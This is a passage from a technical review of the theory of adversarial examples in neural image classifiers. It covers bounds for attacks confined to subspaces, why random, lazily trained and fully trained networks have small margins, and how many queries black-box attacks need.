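Dohmatob and colleagues also prove an upper bound for convex f, which covers attacks that try to move an input into a half-space or a ball. If the alignment is at most α̃ at every positive input, the fooling rate is at most the share of inputs with margin at most α̃ε.

The proof uses the fact that a convex function never falls below its tangent plane. Moving a distance s within V therefore lowers f by at most α̃s times the length of the gradient at the starting input, so the attacker has to move at least the margin divided by α̃.

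They present this as proof that their lower bound is tight. For a half-space, the true fooling rate is exactly the share of points with margin at most αε, and the upper bound matches it. For a ball, the upper bound gives no information specific to subspace attacks. Some points outside the ball lie in V, as do their gradients, so α̃ must be 1. The bound then becomes the share of points with margin at most ε, which also applies to an unrestricted attacker.

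The bound can be repaired by allowing exceptions, since the proof treats each input separately. The fooling rate is then at most the share of inputs with margin at most α̃ε plus the share with alignment above α̃. But with k = 10 and a budget of 32, the repaired bound still allows attacks to succeed on nearly all the outside inputs, while they actually succeed on about 6 per cent. The upper and lower bounds are close only when the budget is so small that curvature matters little.

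### Gradients that hardly change

The gradient of a ReLU network is constant within small regions and jumps at the borders between them, so no finite L bounds its rate of change. The last row of the table covers this case by allowing jumps, provided the gradient at any point within a distance R of an input differs from the gradient at the input by at most θ.

Along the same straight path, f then falls at a rate of at least p − θ, so the attacker reaches the boundary within a distance of f(x)/(p − θ). This distance is at most the margin divided by α − θ/β. If α = 0.1, β = 1 and θ = 0.05, this bound is twice what it would be for a flat boundary. If θ = 0.1 instead, α − θ/β is zero and the theorem gives no bound.

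Small subspaces therefore require a very steady gradient. A random 1,000-dimensional subspace of the space of ImageNet images has an alignment of about 0.08, so the gradient may change by at most 8 per cent of its length while the attacker travels at least 12 times the margin. This requirement is pessimistic because the theorem assumes that the whole change points the wrong way, although only the change along the attacker's path matters.

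For smoothly curved boundaries, the theorem based on L is better. In the ball example with k = 10, the version based on θ covers margins only up to 0.025, half as far as the version based on L.

### Why random networks have small margins

A lower bound on the fooling rate is useful only if many inputs have small margins. Networks with random weights provably have this property. The simplest case is a linear classifier f(x) = w·x whose d weights are independent normal draws with variance 1/d. For an input of length √d, the output is a standard normal variable and the gradient has a length close to 1, so 95 per cent of margins are below 2. For d = 150,528, a margin of 2 is about half a per cent of the input's length.

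*Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Schacham, 2020) extends this to networks of fixed depth in which each layer is much narrower than the one before. For any fixed input and randomly drawn weights, an attacker who continuously follows the gradient will, with high probability, change the sign of the output within a distance of about 1/√d times the input's norm, ignoring logarithmic factors.

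The proof shows that the gradient can't vanish along the way. A random matrix with far fewer rows than columns can still produce every sufficiently short output vector without many of its columns. ReLUs remove columns when they switch units off. The gradient is a product of such matrices, so its length can't fall below a certain value as long as enough units stay on. Over the short distance needed, very few of the units that were clearly on at the start switch off.

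Here the network causes the adversarial examples, whereas in the impossibility theorems the data does. Daniely and Schacham's result applies to any input distribution, including those for which a robust classifier exists. They consider these the interesting cases, since people classify pictures without being fooled in the same way.

They also trained networks with two to eight layers to separate odd from even digits. For most of 1,000 digits, scaled to length 28, they found an adversarial example within a few units. The theorem doesn't cover trained weights, and the experiment could not test the dependence on √d because all the inputs had the same dimension.

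A large gradient does not guarantee success for an attacker confined to a subspace, because the gradient's projection onto the subspace can vanish along the attacker's path. Later work established near-linearity, which is more useful to such an attacker. Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri, Gidel and Tachet des Combes showed in 2021 that a single gradient step is enough to fool random two-layer networks. Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri (2021), in *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks*, proved the same for any fixed number of layers, provided the narrowest layer is not too narrow compared with the widest.

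Bartlett and colleagues write the change in the gradient from one input to a nearby one as a sum of terms, one for each hidden layer. Each term depends on which units in that layer switch on or off, and they show that all the terms are small compared with the gradient. The network is therefore almost linear near the input, so the argument for the linear classifier also applies to it.

They also prove that the number of layers has to be limited. If a random network has at least d³ layers of suitable width, its output varies by only about 1/√d of its value, up to a logarithmic factor, over all inputs of the same length. The output therefore has the same sign for all these inputs, and the network has no adversarial examples. Such a network is useless as a classifier, but it shows that random weights alone don't make a network vulnerable.

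Daniely and Schacham conjectured that convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across an image, behave like the networks they had studied. In 2025, Daniely studied random convolutional networks using isoperimetric inequalities for rotations. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) continues this work.

### Networks that training has barely changed

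In lazy training, each weight stays close to its random starting value. Theorists study this regime because they can prove that wide networks learn successfully in it. *Adversarial Robustness is at Odds with Lazy Training* (Wang, Mianjy and colleagues, 2022) proved that these networks are still vulnerable to adversarial attacks.

The setting is a two-layer ReLU network with m hidden units and inputs of norm 1. The weights into each hidden unit form a vector with a starting norm of about √d, and training may move this vector by at most C₀/√m, where C₀ is a constant. Each output weight is fixed at 1/√m or −1/√m.

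Training can then change each hidden unit's value by at most C₀/√m. Each of the m units has an output weight of size 1/√m, so the network's output can change by at most C₀. The output therefore stays bounded, while the gradient still has length at least √d/4 and varies little near the input. One gradient step with a length of order 1/√d is enough to change the label.

For a given input, the result holds with high probability for all lazily trained networks at once, regardless of the training method. Even adversarial training can't produce a robust network unless the weights leave the lazy regime.

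Wang and colleagues tested this on handwritten 0s and 1s, resized to between 25 and 784 pixels. Their lazily trained networks misclassified less than 1 per cent of unaltered digits. The smallest single-step perturbation that changed the predicted label, as a share of the image vector's length, fell roughly in proportion to 1/√d.

The network had 1,000 hidden units and was trained adversarially, with each weight vector kept within 0.316 of its starting point. Its accuracy under attack collapsed at a perturbation length of about 5/√d, which is 18 per cent of the digit's length for a 784-pixel image (d = 784).

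They then fixed the perturbation at 20 per cent of the length and let the weights move farther. Once the limit on each weight vector's movement exceeded about 25/√m, adversarial training produced networks that withstood every attack in the test. The digits therefore do not explain the vulnerability at that perturbation size, and a proof for lazy networks has little bearing on networks whose weights have moved far.

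The theorem doesn't strictly cover these experiments. It requires between d^2.4 and C₄·exp(d^0.24) hidden units, where C₄ is an unspecified constant. For d = 784, the lower limit is 8.8 million, but the networks had between 1,000 and 100,000 hidden units. If C₄ = 1, the upper limit is about 140, and no width satisfies both limits until d reaches about 3 million. The networks still behaved as predicted, so the limits probably reflect the method of proof.

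### Carrying these results over to subspaces

Dohmatob and colleagues combine their bound for nearly constant gradients with work on random and lazy networks. For random networks, they conclude that a well-aligned subspace contains adversarial perturbations about √d times shorter than the input. The idea is sound, but several of the conditions are more restrictive than they first appear.

The corollary for random networks requires every layer, including the input, to have at least about (log d_max)^(40M) dimensions, where M is the number of layers and d_max is the largest width. If the unstated constant is 1, this is about 10⁸⁶ dimensions for M = 2 and d_max = 150,528. Because d_max is at least as large as the input dimension, enlarging the input eventually raises the requirement too, and a two-layer network can't meet it until the input has about 10²¹⁶ dimensions.

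Even this figure is too low for the proof behind the corollary. Bartlett and colleagues use an exponent of 240 for each hidden layer, which raises the figure to about 10⁷⁸¹ for a two-layer network. The exponent of 40 does appear in their paper, but as part of a lower limit on the radius within which the gradient hardly changes. The proof therefore doesn't cover small networks, though this isn't evidence that they are safe.

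The corollary also assumes that α stays above some fixed positive value as d grows. A random subspace satisfies this only if k is a fixed share of d. In their preprint, Dohmatob and colleagues mention random subspaces with only slightly more than √d dimensions, against which a budget of about d^(1/4) should be enough. This budget is enough for linear classifiers. For random networks, the proof allows a relative change in the gradient of about 1/(log d)^M, which exceeds the alignment of d^(−1/4) when d is very large, so the theorem gives no guarantee.

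A well-chosen subspace can do much better. In a wide two-layer random network, each hidden unit is on for about half of all inputs. The gradient at any input is therefore the sum of two nearly perpendicular parts of about equal length. The first part is the same at every input and equals half the gradient the network would have if every unit were always on. The second depends on which units are on. A line along the first part has an alignment of about 0.71 with the gradient at nearly every input, always with the same sign. So the corollary's condition on α can hold with k = 1, and the same vector lowers the output almost everywhere.

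Some steps in the argument apply results about one fixed input to all inputs at once. For example, Dohmatob and colleagues state that the length of a random network's gradient is at least some constant at every input. But in a two-layer network with no more hidden units than input coordinates, some inputs activate only one hidden unit, and the gradient there shrinks towards zero as the network grows. This error is easy to fix, because a property that is very likely to hold at any given input also holds at most inputs, and the exceptions can be counted in γ or δ.

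Applying the corollary is harder to justify when the output weights have been fitted to data, because fitted weights depend on the other layers. Bartlett and colleagues assume random output weights that are independent of those layers, so the fitted case needs a separate proof.

The corollary for lazy networks has to use the stricter of two definitions of how far the weights may move in training. Dohmatob and colleagues let each weight vector move by about 1/√m of its initial length, while Wang and colleagues allow only about 1/√(md), which is √d times less. Under the looser definition, training can raise the output at an input of length √d to about √d while the gradient's length stays roughly constant. The margin is then comparable to the length of the input, so the small perturbation claimed in the corollary need not exist.

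It then guarantees a fooling rate of at least 1 − δ for every budget between c₅, the largest possible margin, and c₁, the radius within which the gradient is nearly constant. The lower limit should be c₅/(α − θ/β), since an attacker in a subspace needs more than the margin. With C₀ = 10 and a 95 per cent chance that the output bound holds, Wang and colleagues' constants give c₅ ≈ 55. A digit with d = 784 has a length of 28 on this scale, so the budget is large enough to erase it completely.

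The interval must also contain at least one budget. Wang and colleagues can make c₁ as large as they like, but only by increasing d. With their explicit constants, the input needs roughly 10²⁷ dimensions even when the subspace is perfectly aligned.

### The experiments

Dohmatob and colleagues compared their bounds with attacks on networks far smaller than the proofs require. They began with two-layer ReLU networks with 784 inputs and 100 hidden units. The data were normally distributed, and the labels depended on a single coordinate. They tested one version with all weights random and another with only the output weights trained.

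They searched random subspaces of several dimensions with repeated gradient steps. The measured fooling rate was always above the calculated bound, as with the trained LeNets and the ResNet described earlier. Adversarial training lowered the LeNet's fooling rate only slightly. Since a search can miss perturbations, the true fooling rates are at least as high as the measured ones.

Dohmatob and colleagues assumed a constant gradient (R = ∞ and θ = 0), so the plotted curves show only what the theorem would guarantee for a linear classifier with the same margins and alignments. The experiments therefore test whether curvature lowers the fooling rate by more than the slack in the bound.

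The test is loose, especially for small k, where the estimate of δ is poor, so a noticeably curved network could still pass. Measuring the alignment at each input and counting the inputs whose margin is below that alignment times the budget would be more informative. Any difference from the measured fooling rate would then come from curvature or an imperfect search. The tests by Godfrey and colleagues, in which the success curves for different subspace dimensions almost coincided after rescaling, are stronger evidence that networks are close to linear in this sense.

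Dohmatob and colleagues attribute the gap between their curves and the measurements to their use of only first-order information, and say the gap disappears for half-spaces and ellipsoids. It does disappear for half-spaces if one uses the subspace's actual alignment. The ball with k = 10 is a counterexample for ellipsoids, because the bound there is less than a sixth of the true fooling rate.

For the attack along the top eigenvector of the gradient covariance, the paper describes the data in two ways, as 0s against 8s and as ten problems that each separate one digit from the other nine.

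Dohmatob and colleagues suggest using the bound to predict vulnerability in practice, because it requires only the network's outputs and gradients on held-out inputs. A high value is a useful warning if the network is nearly linear, but a low value doesn't show that the network is robust, because the bound may be loose or the curvature may help the attacker.

They say they can't yet extend the proofs to fully trained networks and expect to need new theoretical tools to do so. Proving that the gradient changes slowly would not be enough. For random and lazy networks, the theory also explains why the margins are small. For a fully trained network, the margins and alignments in the bound have to be measured, and the bound doesn't explain why training produces them.

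## Why trained networks have exploitable directions

Random and lazy networks have small margins because of their random starting weights. Once training has moved the weights far from their starting values, small margins must be explained by the data, the training method or both. Most proofs on this question cover binary classifiers with one hidden layer. Many also assume gradient flow, an idealized form of gradient descent with infinitely small steps.

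### Small weights against robustness

A large network can fit the same training examples in many ways. Gradient descent tends to reach some of these solutions and not others, a tendency known as implicit bias. Lyu and Li, and later Ji and Telgarsky, described this bias for a class of networks that includes two-layer ReLU networks. Once the network classifies every training example correctly, gradient flow keeps enlarging the weights, and their proportions approach a solution to a fixed problem: keep the output at least 1 on the correct side of zero for every example, with the smallest possible sum of squared weights. (Strictly, they approach a point that meets the first-order conditions for a minimum, which may not be the minimum itself.)

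For a linear classifier without a constant term, this solution is also the most robust one. With hidden units, small weights and robustness can conflict. Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022), in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, show this with d perpendicular inputs. Let d = 10,000, and let each input have the value 100 in its own coordinate and zero elsewhere. Half the inputs are positive. All three networks below output exactly 1 or −1, as they should, on every input:

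| Network | Sum of squared weights | Distance from each input to the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| One hidden unit per input, which switches on above 50 | 20,000 | 50 |
| One hidden unit per input, which switches on above 0 | 200 | 1.4 |
| One hidden unit per label, which adds up that label's coordinates | 2.8 | 1 |

Vardi and colleagues compare the first two networks, and the third extends the same idea. In the second network, an attacker who starts from a positive input can raise all 5,000 negative coordinates by 0.02 each. The corresponding units then switch on slightly, and their combined output cancels the correct answer. In the third, adding a single vector of length 1 moves every positive input to the decision boundary, and subtracting it does the same for every negative input.

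### One vector for nearly all inputs

Vardi and colleagues prove a similar result for training inputs that are nearly perpendicular. Suppose there are m inputs, each of length √d, and each of the two labels applies to at least a fraction c of them. Then for every network that gradient flow can approach, there is a single vector, no longer than a constant times √(d/(c²m)), that changes the predicted label of every training input when subtracted from the positive inputs and added to the negative ones. The vector points along the sum of the positive inputs minus the sum of the negative ones, so it depends only on the data, not on the network's width or starting weights. Yet if the angle between every two inputs is between 60 and 120 degrees, one can build a network for the same data that withstands every perturbation of length up to √d/8.

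The theorem covers only training inputs, and only up to about d/3 of them if they are exactly perpendicular, or roughly √d if they are random. Vardi and colleagues ran experiments with up to d^1.5 random inputs, for d between 100 and 1,000. A single vector much shorter than √d still changed the network's labels for at least 92 per cent of them. The result was almost the same for networks with between 100 and 8,000 hidden units. Because the training labels were also random, these networks had memorized their examples, and the experiments do not measure the effect on new inputs.

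*The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (Frei, Vardi and colleagues, 2023) extends the result to new inputs and much larger training sets. The data form m clusters, each with one label. The cluster centres have length √d and are nearly perpendicular, and the inputs scatter around them with a standard deviation σ of at most 1 in each coordinate. Gradient flow leads to a network that classifies new inputs accurately, but a single vector, again of length about √(d/(c²m)), changes the label the network gives to nearly all of them.

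The classes here are localized and well separated, so a network can classify them without being vulnerable. Frei and colleagues construct a network with one hidden unit per cluster that withstands perturbations up to √d/8. If the clusters are tight, even a classifier that copies the label of the nearest training example is robust to perturbations of order √d. The trained network is less robust because its output responds to all m cluster directions at once, whereas near each input the robust network responds to only one. For a fixed c, this makes the trained network less robust by a factor of about √m, so the theorem implies little when there are few clusters.

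The conditions are also strict. With ten exactly perpendicular centres, the formula requires d to be at least about 51 million if σ = 1, or about 3,400 if σ = 1/√d.

### Feature averaging

These theorems describe where training ends up after infinitely many steps. In *Feature Averaging*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) study ordinary gradient descent run for a finite time on similar clusters. They prove that each hidden unit's weights come close to a multiple of the average of the cluster centres that share the unit's label, as in the third network in the table. This settles a conjecture by Min and Vidal in a slightly simpler setting, where only the first layer learns.

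The proof assumes very small starting weights and an input dimension at least on the order of m¹⁰, where m is the number of clusters. With ten clusters and a constant of 1, that is ten billion dimensions. But the averaging also appeared in an experiment with ten clusters in 3,072 dimensions, so it probably doesn't need as many dimensions as the proof does.

Li and colleagues also found that they could make the network robust by training it to predict each input's cluster and merging the clusters into two labels only afterwards. Gradient descent then learns each centre separately, and the resulting network withstands perturbations up to order √d. The finer labels alone don't guarantee this, since other networks fit them equally well and are still fragile. The robustness also depends on the implicit bias of gradient descent, which in this case favours a robust network.

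In tests of this remedy, ResNet18 networks trained with all ten labels withstood attacks better than networks trained with two. The two labels were odd and even for MNIST digits, and two groups of five classes for CIFAR-10. Finer labels can be only a partial remedy, though, because networks trained with a thousand ImageNet labels are easy to fool.

Averaging isn't inevitable for clustered data either. *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks* (2026) cites a paper titled *Gradient flow provably learns robust classifiers for orthonormal GMMs*. Orthonormal GMMs are Gaussian clusters with perpendicular centres, so whether averaging occurs must depend on other details of the set-up.

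### Directions the data never use

*Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi, 2023) identifies a different cause. Suppose all the training inputs lie in a linear subspace. Each training step changes a hidden unit's weights by a linear combination of training inputs, so the change also lies in that subspace. The part of the weights perpendicular to the subspace keeps its random starting value.

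A linear classifier shows the effect. Let d = 10,000, and let the only two training inputs have 100 or −100 in the first coordinate and zeros elsewhere. The starting weights are random with a standard deviation of 0.01, a common choice. Suppose training stops when the outputs are 5 and −5, so the first weight is 0.05. The other 9,999 weights have not changed, and together they form a vector of length about 1.

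An attacker who changes only the first coordinate needs a perturbation of length 100, while one who changes only the unused coordinates needs a length of 5 and can use the same vector for both inputs, flipping its sign for one of them. No amount of extra data along the first axis would remove this weakness.

If the initial weights are a tenth as large, the length needed in the unused coordinates rises from 5 to 50. Weight decay, which shrinks every weight by a fixed proportion at each step, has the same effect. If it removes 0.1 per cent per step, the unused weights shrink tenfold in about 2,300 steps, while training on the data keeps restoring the first weight.

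Very long training would also help in principle, because the first weight, the one being used, keeps growing while the others stay fixed. But training stops long before the first weight matches the length of the rest, which would require an output of 100, where the logistic loss is about e⁻¹⁰⁰.

For two-layer ReLU networks, Melamed and colleagues prove that the gradient's component outside the data subspace is very likely to have length at least

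√(½ × share of hidden units switched on × share of dimensions unused).

With half the units on and nearly all dimensions unused, this is 0.5. A separate proof shows that a short perturbation exists. The same direction works for every input in the data subspace, but the proof requires far more unused dimensions than hidden units. Even if nearly all of the 150,528 dimensions of an ImageNet picture were unused, the proof would cover only about 200 hidden units. Its upper bound on the perturbation's length is also loose. If a quarter of the units are on and push the output the right way, an output of 5 gives a bound of about 226, over half the length of a typical input on this scale.

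They also trained three-layer networks on MNIST digits reduced to their top 32 principal components. Smaller starting weights in the first layer made the networks more robust to unrestricted attacks and to attacks outside the 32 dimensions, but almost no more robust to attacks within them. Small starting weights wouldn't prevent feature averaging either, since the proof that it occurs assumes them.

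### The dimpled manifold

Researchers commonly assume that real pictures lie near a curved surface, or manifold, rather than exactly in a linear subspace. This surface has far fewer dimensions than the space around it. In *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021) propose that training first brings the decision boundary very close to the surface, then makes shallow dents in the boundary so that each training picture ends up on the correct side. In this model, a short step perpendicular to the surface is enough to cross the boundary, and it needn't make the picture look any more like the target class.

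Both stages are visible in small networks trained on points along a line or in a plane. For a ResNet50 trained on CIFAR-10, only the average distance from test pictures to the decision boundary could be measured. That distance fell quickly in the first few epochs (passes through the training data) and then fluctuated, which is consistent with the two-stage model but doesn't reveal any dents in the boundary.

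They also used autoencoders to approximate the surface around each picture and compared attacks along it with attacks perpendicular to it:

| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of an ordinary perturbation divided by its part along the surface | 3.7 | 5.6 | 5.5 |
| The same for a random vector | 7.0 | 4.9 | 6.5 |
| Length needed along the surface, relative to an unrestricted attack | 3.6 | 6.2 | 5.7 |
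| Length needed perpendicular to it | 1.03 | 1.01 | 1.02 |

The evidence for the model is mixed, although Shamir and colleagues take these results as strong support for it. If networks favoured directions perpendicular to the surface, the values in the first row would be well above those in the second. They are slightly higher for CIFAR-10 and lower for the other two datasets. Adversarial perturbations are nearly perpendicular to the surface mainly because almost all directions are nearly perpendicular to it.

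The last two rows add little independent evidence. For a linear classifier, the length needed along the surface is the unrestricted length divided by the alignment (the ratio in the first row). This predicts 1.04, 1.02 and 1.02 for the last row. Local linearity therefore accounts for nearly all of the difference between the two attacks.

The approximate surface was also far from the pictures. Shamir and colleagues report an average distance of 38.8 between ImageNet pictures and their reconstructions, although their mean squared error implies about 3.9. The unrestricted perturbations were about 0.15 long, so even the smaller distance is about 26 times as large.

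### Features that share directions

A hidden layer can represent more features than it has dimensions if the features' directions aren't all perpendicular. This is called superposition. It works well when few features are active at once, but each active feature slightly changes the readings of others. In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), vulnerability to adversarial examples more than tripled as superposition formed in small artificial networks. The paper makes only cautious claims about how much of real networks' vulnerability this explains.

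To see how an attacker can use the interference, suppose the correct label is the largest of four totals, A, B, C and D. A network stores only two numbers, A − C and B − D, and outputs "A" when the first is larger than the second and both are positive. With totals of 1, 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, the stored numbers are 0.9 and 0.7. If the attacker lowers A and D by slightly more than 0.05 and raises B and C by the same amount, the network outputs "B", although A is still the largest total. This perturbation has a length of about 0.1, while making B the largest total would require a length of about 0.14.

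Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, studied larger versions of this task. With 90 labels compressed into 30 dimensions, the perturbations that an attack found had an average cosine similarity of 0.92 with the direction they predicted. This close match is largely expected, because for their linear networks the predicted direction is the gradient of the difference between two scores, which a gradient-based attack is almost bound to follow. Without compression, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples.

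The transfer experiment is more informative because it compares attacks across separately trained networks. Depending on the correlations in the training data, these networks arranged their features differently or almost identically. As the arrangements became more similar, the share of attacks that transferred between networks rose from 5 to 98 per cent.

One experiment on image classifiers forced the last layer of vision transformers through a narrow bottleneck, then tested whether interference between labels predicted how an attack affected the scores of labels other than the original and the target. On CIFAR-10, the correlation was 0.89 with a two-dimensional bottleneck but only 0.16 with ten dimensions, one per label. However, the two-dimensional network was only 59 per cent accurate, too low for practical use, while the ten-dimensional one was 89 per cent accurate.

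Without a bottleneck, stronger weight decay reduced the number of dimensions the network effectively used from 29 to 6 and raised the correlation from 0.14 to 0.79. Stevinson and colleagues infer that weight decay may create vulnerability. A higher correlation means that attacks follow the interference more closely, not that shorter perturbations succeed, so the result is compatible with Melamed and colleagues' finding, even though the inference seems to contradict it.

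In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) argue that superposition may be the main cause of adversarial examples. In small artificial networks, more superposition made attacks easier and adversarial training reduced superposition, although some adversarially trained networks were more robust than their level of superposition would suggest. Gorton and Lewis could neither control nor directly measure superposition in ResNet18, so they trained sparse autoencoders, which try to separate a layer's activity into individual features. The autoencoders reconstructed activity more accurately in adversarially trained networks, which Gorton and Lewis interpret as a sign of less superposition. At the network's last stage, pictures altered by a multi-step attack activated 2.8 times as many features as ordinary pictures, but those altered by a single-step attack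 activated only 1.02 times as many. These results are reasonable evidence that superposition contributes to adversarial examples, but not that it is the main cause.

*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) gives a reason to expect exploitable directions to have several causes. It distinguishes adversarial examples that manipulate fragile but predictive patterns in the data from those that don't. Adversarially trained networks remained highly resistant to the second kind, even at perturbation sizes where the first kind fooled them.

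### Which accounts predict a shared subspace

A fixed subspace can beat a random one only if many inputs share its useful directions. An attacker who doesn't know the weights also needs different networks to share those directions.

| Account | Shared by many inputs? | Shared by separately trained networks? |
|---|---|---|
| Implicit bias on clusters | Yes, a single line | Yes, the data determine the line |
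| Unused directions | Yes, a single line | No, the line depends on the starting weights |
| Dimpled manifold | Not in general | Left as an open problem |
| Superposition | In linear networks, a subspace no larger than the hidden layer | Only if the data lead to similar arrangements |

The dimpled manifold model predicts that perturbations exist, but not that they share a subspace across pictures, because the directions perpendicular to a curved surface change from place to place. Superposition doesn't ensure a shared subspace of pixel changes in a deep network either. Labels may interfere in the same way for every picture, but the pixel changes that exploit this interference can differ between pictures.

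Unused directions can't fully explain why networks trained on photographs are vulnerable, because universal vectors often fool networks other than the one they were made for. Attacks that use low frequencies also work well, even though photographs vary most along them. When Pfrommer and colleagues restricted an attack to components that CIFAR-10 pictures hardly use, it needed larger perturbations than an unrestricted attack.

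The cluster results fit the measured transfer best, but they predict that inputs share adversarial directions more than they do in practice. With equal numbers of positive and negative clusters, the shared line in a feature-averaging network has an alignment of at least 0.71 with the gradient at nearly every input. If ImageNet networks had such a line and nearly flat boundaries, a universal vector about 1.5 times as long as the typical shortest perturbation for a single photograph would fool them on most photographs. The universal vectors that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found were roughly 40 times as long as that typical shortest perturbation.

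## How many queries an attacker needs

Even if a subspace contains good perturbations, the attacker still has to find one. Against a nearly linear classifier, the number of queries this takes follows from the same geometry as the square-root rule.

### What the answers reveal

Suppose the attacker sees scores and tests q perpendicular directions of length 1. Moving the picture slightly along one of them and measuring the change in score gives the gradient's component in that direction. After q tests, the attacker knows the gradient's projection onto the span of the test directions and nothing about the rest, so that projection is the best guess at the gradient. The cosine of the angle between this guess and the true gradient is the alignment of the span, which is about √(q/d) for random directions.

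As with the alignment of a subspace, a guess with cosine c requires a perturbation 1/c times as long as the margin. For a linear classifier, an attacker with budget ε therefore needs about

q = d · (margin/ε)²

queries. If the attacker accepts a perturbation ten times as long as the margin, q is 1 per cent of d, or about 1,500 queries for an ImageNet picture. Getting within twice the margin takes a quarter of d, or about 37,600.

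If the gradient is equally likely to point in any direction, no choice of query directions beats the formula on average. The unseen part of the gradient remains equally likely to point in any of the remaining directions, regardless of the answers so far. To do better, the attacker has to know something about the gradient in advance.

### When a subspace saves queries

A subspace V can supply that knowledge. If the gradient has length 1, its projection onto V has length α. Testing q random directions inside V recovers about √(q/k) of that projection, so the cosine is about

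α√(q/k), for q up to k.

After k tests the attacker knows the whole projection, and the cosine can rise no further than α.

For a random subspace, α is about √(k/d). The formula then gives √(k/d) · √(q/k) = √(q/d), the same as in the full space. A random subspace therefore saves no queries, and it limits how good the estimate can get. A well-aligned subspace divides the number of queries by α²d/k. For the 2,352 low-frequency dimensions, with their estimated alignment of 0.63, that factor is about 25:

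| Cosine wanted | Perturbation, as a multiple of the margin | Queries, all directions | Queries, low frequencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 20 | 376 | 15 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 1,505 | 59 |
| 0.3 | 3.3 | 13,548 | 533 |
| 0.63 | 1.6 | 59,745 | 2,352 |
| 0.7 | 1.4 | 73,759 | Impossible |

The low-frequency versions of the early attacks saved much less than this, cutting the median number of queries by a factor of about 3.6 at best. The calculation covers a single gradient estimate on a flat boundary, whereas those attacks take many steps, and the 0.63 figure is only an estimate.

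### Labels instead of scores

An attacker who sees only labels can estimate the gradient at the decision boundary by taking small test steps and checking which side of the boundary each one lands on. *HopSkipJumpAttack* (Chen, Jordan and Wainwright, 2019) introduced this method, and QEBA later restricted the steps to subspaces.

The upper limit of α√(B/k) on the cosine, for a batch of B directions, omits a constant factor that appears in the theorem by Li and colleagues. They show that this constant lies between 2/π and 1, and when k is large it is √(2/π), or about 0.8. With 100 queries on an ImageNet picture, the expected cosine is therefore about 0.021 in the full space and 0.041 in a subspace with a sixteenth of the dimensions and an alignment of 0.5.

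Hiding the scores therefore reduces the cosine by only a fifth, and the attacker could make up the loss with 57 per cent more queries. The attacker also has to reach the boundary, but a binary search with Chen and colleagues' settings does this in about 26 queries per round.

Chen and colleagues prove that their gradient estimate, averaged over infinitely many batches, points along the true gradient as the test steps shrink to zero. The estimate from a single batch of 100 is nearly 89 degrees off on average, so we can't use this theorem to work out how many queries an attack needs. They also prove that an attacker who knows the exact gradient ends up at a point where the perturbation is perpendicular to the boundary, as it is at the nearest boundary point. Neither theorem covers the attack as they ran it, with a poor estimate in every round.

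The test steps must be short because curvature can change the sign of an answer. Li and colleagues give a lower bound on the cosine that accounts for curvature, but it uses the length of the whole gradient when it should use the length of the gradient's projection onto V. With that correction, a subspace allows test steps α√(d/k) times as long. This factor is 1 for a random subspace, so a random subspace doesn't help here either.

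The linear calculation comes fairly close to the measured performance of HopSkipJump. On a ResNet-50, the median perturbation length was 9.75 after 1,000 queries, 2.30 after 5,000 and 0.84 after 20,000. The shortest perturbations that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found for ImageNet networks had a length of roughly 0.2. If margins are typically that size, a single estimate from the same number of labels would give perturbation lengths of 3.1, 1.4 and 0.69. The comparison is rough because the 0.2 comes from other networks, but it suggests that small margins are enough to explain why an unrestricted attack can succeed with this many queries.

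### Query complexity

In *Query complexity of adversarial attacks*, Grzegorz Głuch and Rüdiger Urbanke define the cost of attacking a learning method, as opposed to one known classifier. Their attacker has unlimited computing power and knows the data distribution, the correct labels and the training procedure, but not the training examples. The attack has two stages:

1. The attacker asks for the labels of up to q inputs, choosing each one after seeing the earlier answers.
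2. The attacker commits to a rule that gives every possible input a perturbation of length at most ε, and can ask nothing more.

The attack succeeds if the rule causes errors on at least half as many inputs as an attacker with complete knowledge of the classifier could. The query complexity is the smallest q that lets some attacker succeed for 99 per cent of training sets.

If the training procedure involves no randomness, an attacker who knew the training examples could repeat the training and would need no queries. The training set therefore works like a password, and the lower bound depends on how hard it is to guess. Let s be the highest probability with which any single rule, chosen without queries, succeeds against the trained classifier. The attacker then needs at least

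log₂(0.99/s)

queries. Głuch and Urbanke prove this using entropy, but a counting argument gives the same result. There are at most 2^q possible sequences of q yes-or-no answers, so the attacker ends up with one of at most 2^q rules. Each rule works for at most a share s of training sets, so together they cover at most 2^q · s, which has to reach 0.99.

If the best rule works against one trained classifier in a million, the attacker needs at least 20 queries. To guarantee that the attacker needs at least 1,000 queries, that fraction would have to be about 10⁻³⁰¹.

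### Nearest neighbours

Głuch and Urbanke found such tiny probabilities in two artificial examples. One uses a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each input the label of the closest training example. The two classes lie on parallel lines of length m, a distance z apart, with 2m training examples in total. An input in a long gap between examples on one line can get the wrong label when pushed slightly towards the other line.

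Finding one gap tells the attacker almost nothing about where the others are, so the attacker has to find each one separately. If z is large enough and the budget is z/10, the number of queries grows in proportion to m. By contrast, if the classifier were a straight line, two binary searches would locate it regardless of the number of training examples.

This theorem doesn't cover an attacker who needs only half the best possible success, because the proof requires more than three quarters. An attacker can move every input straight towards the other line without making any queries. If z is 5 times the average gap and m is very large, a direct calculation shows that this achieves about 70 per cent of the best possible success. The query complexity under the original definition is therefore zero in this case.

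### Spherical caps

The other example uses two concentric spheres, with radii 1 and 1.3. All the classifier's errors lie in a cap, the part of one sphere beyond a flat cut, which contains 1 per cent of that sphere. The attacker knows the cap's size but not its direction. The budget is about 2.3/√d, just enough for an attacker who knows the direction to reach the cap from half the sphere. Głuch and Urbanke prove that an attacker who doesn't know it needs a number of queries proportional to d to come close to that success rate.

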